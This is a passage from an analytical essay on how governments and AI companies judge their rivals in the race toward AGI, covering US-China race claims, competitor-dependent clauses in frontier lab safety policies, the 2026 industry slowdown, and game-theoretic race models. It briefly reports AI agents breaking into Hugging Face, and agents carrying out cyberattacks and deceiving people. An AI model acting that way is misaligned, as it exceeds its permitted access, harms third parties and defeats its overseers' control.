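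The report was also careless about the technology. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a closed model, though it is a company. It defined AGI both as a system "as good as" humans and as one that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which left it unclear what a programme would have to build to succeed.

None of this proves Helberg wrong, and Lovely does not claim it does. The commissioners may have known things they could not publish, as Eisenhower did in 1960. But the report recommended that Congress commit to an enormous programme without giving members enough evidence to judge whether there was a race to win. The commission's model, the Manhattan Project, had itself begun as an effort to beat Germany to the bomb, when Germany was not making a comparable effort to build one.

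The commission could have cited better evidence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include any chatbot. The same statement also called for attention to the risks. The statement shows that the leadership was thinking about general AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, but not that it had ordered anyone to build AGI first.

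China's main AI policy since then has focused on adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods and government, and sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials reporting progress in December 2026 said that over 30 per cent of large industrial firms were using AI and that developers had produced more than 400 models of humanoid robot. They also promised support for advanced chips, basic algorithms, brain-inspired AI and "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave. Some researchers see the last two as routes to AGI, but officials could equally want them for robots, so support for this research is consistent with both a race to AGI and an industrial policy.

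In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

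That qualification matters because a government might well hide a sprint. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme partly through a nominally civilian organisation, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Still, training a leading model takes a large data centre full of advanced chips, and a national sprint would probably need many of them, much as a force of 500 Soviet missiles would have needed many construction workers. Leading Chinese companies also let anyone, including Americans, download their models, which would be at odds with a hidden sprint. The lack of visible signs is therefore some evidence against a very large programme. It is much weaker evidence against a sprint by a small team with a better algorithm, or against Chinese leaders deciding to sprint later.

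### DeepSeek and the aims of Chinese companies

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed almost as well as the best one OpenAI was then selling. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the release a wake-up call, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

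Andreessen's comparison was apt in a way he may not have intended, because Sputnik was a real achievement that led to the exaggerated forecasts of the missile gap. R1 was also a real achievement, and good evidence that a Chinese company could get within months of the American frontier. But it was weak evidence that the Chinese state was racing to AGI, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research. Many people also misread R1's cost. DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million covered the computing for the final training run of an earlier model, on which it built R1, and left out the research and failed experiments that came before.

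DeepSeek wants to build AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said so in 2024 and added that his problem was getting advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was his company's main goal in AI, and Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Executives have reason to say such things whether or not they believe them, because ambitious goals attract researchers and investors, but AI executives in California have the same incentive. Some Chinese companies are in a race to AGI if stating the goal and spending heavily on it are enough to count.

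How much that reveals about China depends on how closely the companies follow the state. Beijing does intervene. In 2026 it blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool whose founders were Chinese. A government that can stop a sale could probably also take over a promising AGI project. That is a reason to watch the companies, but it does not show that the government has ordered them to pursue AGI.

### The case for acting as if the race is real

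One can argue that the United States should race without proving that Beijing has already decided to. Chinese companies say they want AGI, and the state helps pay for AI research, including through a national investment fund of about 60 billion yuan set up in January 2025. Intentions can also change faster than capabilities. China is only months behind, so if the US government waits for proof of a Chinese sprint, it may lose most of its lead before the proof arrives. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Officials who explain away such signs may repeat the mistake of 1947, when the CIA set aside the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld.

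Misjudging a rival could also do more harm with AGI than it did with missiles. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could give one country a decisive military advantage and make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead that it could "cash in" by slowing down for safety work at the most dangerous stage.

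Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is also dangerous. The United States might lose, or the race could start a war, for example if one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. The winner might also lose control of the AI it had built, which could be fatal for everyone. They doubt Aschenbrenner's plan in particular because it assumes that China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. The plan also depends on how long the lead is. On Epoch's average, the United States could do about seven months of extra safety work before Chinese developers caught up, but a government determined to stay seven months ahead could not use any of that time for safety work.

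The argument from caution therefore supports some policies much better than others. Protecting American models from theft and collecting better intelligence on Chinese data centres have fairly little downside if China turns out not to be racing. Cutting safety tests to save a few weeks, however, would expose the United States to a risk for nothing if China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that it is.

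### Who gains from the claim

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, has written that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He then worked with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim to trace how the technology industry had used that story. Liu's summary of their work, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, starts soon after the 2017 plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators investigating the misuse of his users' data that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Rendall and colleagues quote him making a similar case in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

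Companies that sell AI to the military used the claim to ask for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit from the build-out he recommended.

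Many people who make the claim stand to gain from it, but this does not show that the claim won them the contracts, since the Pentagon had other reasons to buy AI. They may also believe it. Liu accepts that some do, and Aschenbrenner may have invested in his forecast because he thought it was right. A speaker's interest also does not make a statement false, as the American army's and navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles showed.

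More worryingly, the claim that China is racing to AGI has been used to support many different policies. The Biden administration cited the race when it restricted chip exports to China. Trump officials still cited the race but reversed much of that policy, arguing against regulation at home while allowing some H200 chip sales to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants tighter export controls because of the race. The claim is useful to opposing camps, as the British fear of German bombers was in the 1930s, so few people have a reason to check it.

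The critics have interests too. Many of them want AI development to slow down, which is easier to defend if nobody else is racing. Some of the funding also comes from the same source on both sides of the dispute. Liu discloses that *Transformer*'s main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at two research institutes that she says helped to shape the Biden administration's policy. And the fact that Americans promote the story of a race is only limited evidence against it, because they would also be the ones talking about it if Chinese leaders were racing quietly.

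### How Beijing reads Washington

Chinese officials publicly complain that American AI policy is exclusionary, but they do not usually describe it as a race to AGI. When a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning on 16 November 2026 about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, she replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to the Chinese news service Yicai (2026). Her colleague Guo Jiakun had said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

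Wang Yi, the foreign minister, came closer to addressing misperception. On 13 November he told American visitors in Beijing that China would not become another United States, and asked each country to view the other objectively and rationally. He also objected to needlessly treating technology as a matter of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), which relays the Communist Party's account of the meeting. All these officials spoke to foreign audiences shortly before or after a summit, so their words are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders say in private.

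Chinese scholars have been a little franker. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in November that strategic competition could not easily be changed, and that the two countries had to stop domestic politics from taking their relations hostage. He was attributing American hostility partly to quarrels inside Washington. American officials who say "China" is racing, and mean the party, the ministries and DeepSeek all at once, are more likely to overestimate how united their rival is.

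A Chinese analyst who wanted to show that the United States was racing would have plenty to cite. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Lovely observed in 2024 that, of the two powers, only the United States had a government commission publicly calling for a militarised race to superintelligence. But the commission only gives advice, and Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to a race would hardly have loosened its controls on chip sales to its rival.

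American vocabulary can also mislead China. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now says "super intelligence", or SI, when it means AI of any kind. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry would say only that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Anyone in Beijing who reads that Washington is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" could easily think the United States has adopted a new goal, when it has only changed its name for AI.

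### The summits of 2026 and the AI dialogue

The two governments began to discuss some of this in 2026, and Trump and Xi had met three times that year by November. Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little more had followed.

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to launch a dialogue between the governments |
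| 20 September | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, New York | Talks on AI alongside trade |
| 23–25 September | Trump and Xi, Washington | Agreement on a dialogue, with another round in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Spoken agreement on human control of military AI, according to Bessent |
| 27 November | Planned session of the dialogue | Unconfirmed |

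ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' versions of the September agreement. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two versions otherwise match closely. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions what either country is trying to build.

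It is unclear when the dialogue began. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the New York talks on AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. On 8 October a reporter asked when the first meeting would be, and Mao told him to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese site Wallstreetcn (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) later counted the September meeting as the first session and reported that the two sides had confirmed the next one for 27 November. It added that Bessent had said on the 10th that preparations were under way. Whether the delegations met as planned is unconfirmed.

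Bessent had raised expectations in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He spoke of the incident channel as agreed. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the channel as something the two countries had only agreed in principle to explore, with its scope still unclear.

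The agreement on military AI is just as loose. Bessent told an American broadcaster that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account called only in general terms for keeping AI under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

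An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might take it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel would likely be used when an agent gains unauthorised access. He adds that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

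Beijing would learn through such a channel that a particular intrusion was an accident, but neither government would learn whether the other was racing to AGI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. That could help a little, since a government that fears losing control of AGI has a reason not to rush towards it. But Trump has ruled out much openness about the technology itself, saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

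## AI companies: safety commitments that depend on beliefs about competitors

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, also act on beliefs about their rivals, and some have written those beliefs into their safety policies. A company may delay a dangerous model or relax its safeguards depending on what it thinks a competitor has built or is about to build. In 2026 some of these companies slowed down and called for the whole industry to do the same, which let outsiders partly check what the companies had assumed about one another.

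### Founded because of a rival

OpenAI began as a response to Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Musk's later lawsuit against the company made public both that email and one from 2017, in which Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one.

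The founders were right about Google's capability. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. The founders had less evidence about Google's intentions. Google had built a chatbot by 2021 but released one only in 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, so it may have been in less of a hurry than they feared. But the delay is weak evidence of how fast Google's researchers were working.

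In a Charter passage reprinted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. People who started a company because they distrusted a rival are unlikely to decide that the rival deserves their help.

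Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast would be reckless. He and his co-founders therefore sought a "middle way". They would build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies would have to compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top".

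The argument assumes that others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, much as the American scientists of 1942 assumed that Germany would build a bomb. Anthropic's founders had better evidence, since they had just worked for a company that was trying to build powerful AI, but they could not know how fast that company would have moved without competition from Anthropic.

### The clauses on competitors

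Before February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that the company "didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

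The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Commitment | What the company must believe about its rivals | What it then does |
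|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | There is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delays until its own precautions are at least as good |
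| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | There is "strong evidence" that the safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic no more | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI | A rival has released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | May change its own requirements |

Anthropic judges its rivals' position itself. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions and settles how to interpret the policy. Anthropic does not define a significant lead or list the evidence that would establish one, and it concedes that it will often lack information and have to use its "best judgment". Outside reviewers may criticise the reasoning in its risk reports, but their listed tasks do not include estimating how close competitors are.

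The burden of proof matters more than who judges the evidence. The appendix requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its close rivals are careful. It will usually have neither, because it cannot see inside other companies. If it overestimates its rivals' progress, it will continue even though it has time to stop. It may still pause voluntarily, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

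Anthropic also has an interest in whether it is judged to be ahead of its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. The new version creates a similar incentive not to admit to a lead. But Anthropic also has to persuade investors and customers that it is ahead, so it has reasons to err in both directions.

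An April 2025 update of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most serious risks from its models, allows the company to change its requirements because of a rival's release. OpenAI said it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly admit that it was making a change. It would also have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". An internal safety group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides, according to The Decoder.

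It is easier to verify that a rival has released a model than to verify which company is ahead, because outsiders can test a released model but not one that a rival may finish in three months. The rival's safeguards are harder to judge than the release, because outsiders can't see some of them, such as monitoring users for misuse.

Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the provision. Its wording suggests that OpenAI would stay more protective than the rival it is reacting to. If so, two companies with the same rule could not keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, since the less careful one could not use the rule to justify going lower. But a single careless company could still lower the standard for all the others.

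Google DeepMind and Meta included looser versions of the same idea in frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so it had less reason to hold back a model if other companies' models already posed the same danger.

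### The case for not falling behind

Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that the world becomes less safe if a careful company stops alone. If others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

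*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how a leading company can influence the others. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it is specific enough for those companies to confirm or deny.

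Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects it can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. He also objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race, and that a company can influence its rivals from second place.

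The loss of influence also depends on how long the delay is. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. If the rival is one month behind, the same delay puts Anthropic about two weeks behind, which would hardly drive away its researchers, though a year's pause might. The argument therefore justifies refusing some delays but not all, and Anthropic has to estimate its lead to tell which.

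Anthropic's experience suggests that it can withstand some delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history.

### The letter and the September essay

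In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

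Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Some employees went further, including Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

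OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, the next month for a little more than two weeks. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler added that the companies had no formal agreement to do so.

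In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that they start by admitting embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access inside the company. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis also agreed, and Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

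In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) took Amodei's warning about commercial racing seriously but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic kept releasing models after the essay, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more on 9 November. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" when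 leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them, but smaller research projects continued.

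*Tech Trenches* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. But it accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, though it does not show that the delay lasted six weeks.

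A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than humans an AI system could be. Regulators or companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of UA.News' report, says they did not explain what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

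Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. This was one of the two developments that had alarmed Amodei. The releases suggest that Hassabis's agreement was not enough to hold back a product, but they don't prove that he was insincere, since Google may have trained the models before he spoke.

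Even Alexandr Wang, who had bought the "AI War" advertisement and now ran Meta's AI division, said that society must never accept being handed over to AI, according to *UA.News*.

### Were they wrong about each other?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down to their own disadvantage, which refutes the most pessimistic belief, that a rival will never do so. But OpenAI paused because its own agents had misbehaved, and Anthropic paused because it wanted higher standards for its next model. Neither company has shown that it would slow down because a rival had, or that it would slow down for long enough to lose its position.

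The September statements are harder to interpret. Axios described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that is right, a company's beliefs about its rivals would not affect its choice. The companies themselves describe a different situation, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same.

Suppose a company rates the outcome at 4 if everyone slows, 3 if only it races, 2 if everyone races and 0 if only it slows. If it thinks all its rivals will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should slow only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each of four rivals independently has a 90 per cent chance of slowing, the chance that all four will slow is about 66 per cent, just below the threshold. The company would race even though it trusted each rival and preferred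 a general slowdown.

Public agreement would do little to raise *p*. Even a company that meant to race would want its rivals to slow, because it prefers racing alone to everyone racing, and it could say "Dario is right" without committing to slow down itself. Musk, for example, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and founded xAI the same year.

A conditional promise requires almost nothing of a company until others meet the condition. Lawfare quotes one leading company's statement that it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The signatures of Pachocki and Zhao are better evidence, because they show that the research leaders at OpenAI and Meta were concerned about the danger. But they signed a statement that competition stops companies from slowing down alone, which Anthropic had already assumed in February.

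The agreement of 2026 does not show that earlier beliefs about rivals were mistaken, either. Rivals may have been as unwilling to slow down in 2023 as everyone supposed, and changed their minds when the danger became harder to deny. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that many technology leaders opposed the pause proposed in 2023, and that Amodei says the models of that time could not carry out cyberattacks or deceive people to any significant degree. By 2026 the companies had seen their own agents do both.

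Even after the statements, the companies acted as if the matter was unsettled. In November Amodei argued to Congress that only a law could ensure that most developers complied. OpenAI's researchers still warned that without common rules, cautious companies would lose to reckless ones. They proposed tracking models' capabilities by measuring how well each model predicts text. But Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate this differently, so a company could not easily use the figures to tell whether a rival had slowed down.

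## When accurate information about a rival makes a race safer

If AI companies could tell whether a rival had really slowed down, each could better judge whether to slow down itself. The value of that knowledge depends on what a company would do without it and on how the rival would respond. In the simplest case, the rival doesn't respond at all.

### What a critic is worth

Suppose a government is deciding whether to sprint for a new technology. Say, for illustration, that the added danger from sprinting amounts to 20 units of harm, whatever the rival is doing. Not sprinting leads to 100 units of harm if the rival is sprinting and none if it is not. The government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is sprinting.

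Without more information, holding back has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the government sprints and loses 20. It should sprint whenever the chance is above 20 per cent, where the two losses are equal.

If the government knew for certain whether the rival was sprinting, it would sprint only when the rival did. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 20 = 6, so perfect information is worth 14.

Now suppose the government consults a critic who is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the rival is sprinting. The critic says "racing" 38 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). The chance that the rival is sprinting is then 0.24/0.38, or 63 per cent, so the government sprints. The critic says "not racing" the other 62 per cent of the time. The chance of a sprint is then 0.06/0.62, or about 10 per cent, so the government holds back. Its expected loss is 0.38 × 20 for sprinting plus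 0.06 × 100 for wrongly holding back, or 13.6. The critic is therefore worth 6.4, less than half as much as perfect information.

A weaker critic may be worth nothing. If the critic is right with probability *q*, the government should hold back on hearing "not racing" only if

0.3(1 − *q*) × 100 < 20 × [0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q*],

which requires *q* to be above 24/38, or about 63 per cent. When a critic who is right 60 per cent of the time says "not racing", the chance of a sprint is still 22 per cent, so the government sprints anyway. A critic who always says "racing" is worth nothing either, despite being right every time the rival is racing. Team B, whose members were chosen for their sombre view of the Soviet Union, came close to this.

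A critic can also be valuable by prompting a sprint. If the government had put the chance that its rival was racing at 10 per cent, it would have held back, with an expected loss of 10. The critic who is right 80 per cent of the time would reduce that loss to 7.2, because on hearing "racing" the government would raise its estimate to 31 per cent and sprint.

In a decision like this, a government that reasons correctly cannot lose by learning more, since it can always ignore what it learns. This no longer holds if the rival also learns something and reacts.

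### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

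Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

They compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

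| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest in both columns when the teams know nothing. In the left-hand column, such a team raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points if it cuts its safety level by 0.1, but it also adds 10 points to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The added risk cancels the gain, so both teams stay at complete safety.

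A team that knows its own capability can adjust its safety level accordingly. With an enmity of 1, it sets that level at half its capability, so weak teams take large risks and strong ones take few. Since the stronger team always wins, the danger is high only when both are weak.

When every team has full information, the risk depends on how far the leader is ahead of the second team. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, because the second team then gains nothing by reducing its own safety further. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more means no risk.

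Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. There is a 19 per cent chance that their capabilities differ by less than a tenth of the range, but only a 1 per cent chance that both fall in the bottom tenth. This is why full disclosure is the most dangerous condition in the left-hand column, where skill counts for a lot. In the right-hand column, skill counts for little, so nearly every team that knows only its own capability takes large risks. Disclosure makes that race slightly safer because some teams learn that they have a comfortable lead.

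The harmful effect, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information", is weaker when there are more competitors. If the left-hand column had five teams instead of two, the risk would be 60 per cent when they know nothing and about 67 per cent in each of the other two conditions. In a race with that many competitors, persuading some to merge could matter more than controlling what they know.

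### When disclosure helps

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. They kept the capabilities, safety levels and enmity, but made a state's chance of winning

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, *k*₁ is the state's capability minus its safety level, and *k*₂ is the rival's. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning. If *m* is 10, the same lead gives it 73 per cent, so small sacrifices of safety are far more tempting.

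Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb a little more effort would bring them. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready.

In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to win. The first effect is stronger in races that are not very decisive, so disclosing capabilities makes those races safer than if each state knew only its own. In highly decisive races between bitter rivals, disclosure makes the race more dangerous. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, disclosure began to increase the risk when decisiveness reached about 6. The increase can be small, however. At the same enmity and μ, Armstrong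 and his colleagues' formulas, which describe the extreme case of perfect decisiveness, give a risk of about 49 per cent with or without disclosure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is best in the early stages of a new field and secrecy is best near the finish. This advice is hard to follow because competitors must know which stage they have reached. In the model, both states know how decisive the race is, but in practice, a government that wrongly thinks a breakthrough is near may cut corners for an advantage that doesn't exist.

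The historical examples include two close races. The public launch of Sputnik pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. These cases show that the effects are possible, but four examples chosen to fit a model can't show how common such effects are.

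### Who cuts corners?

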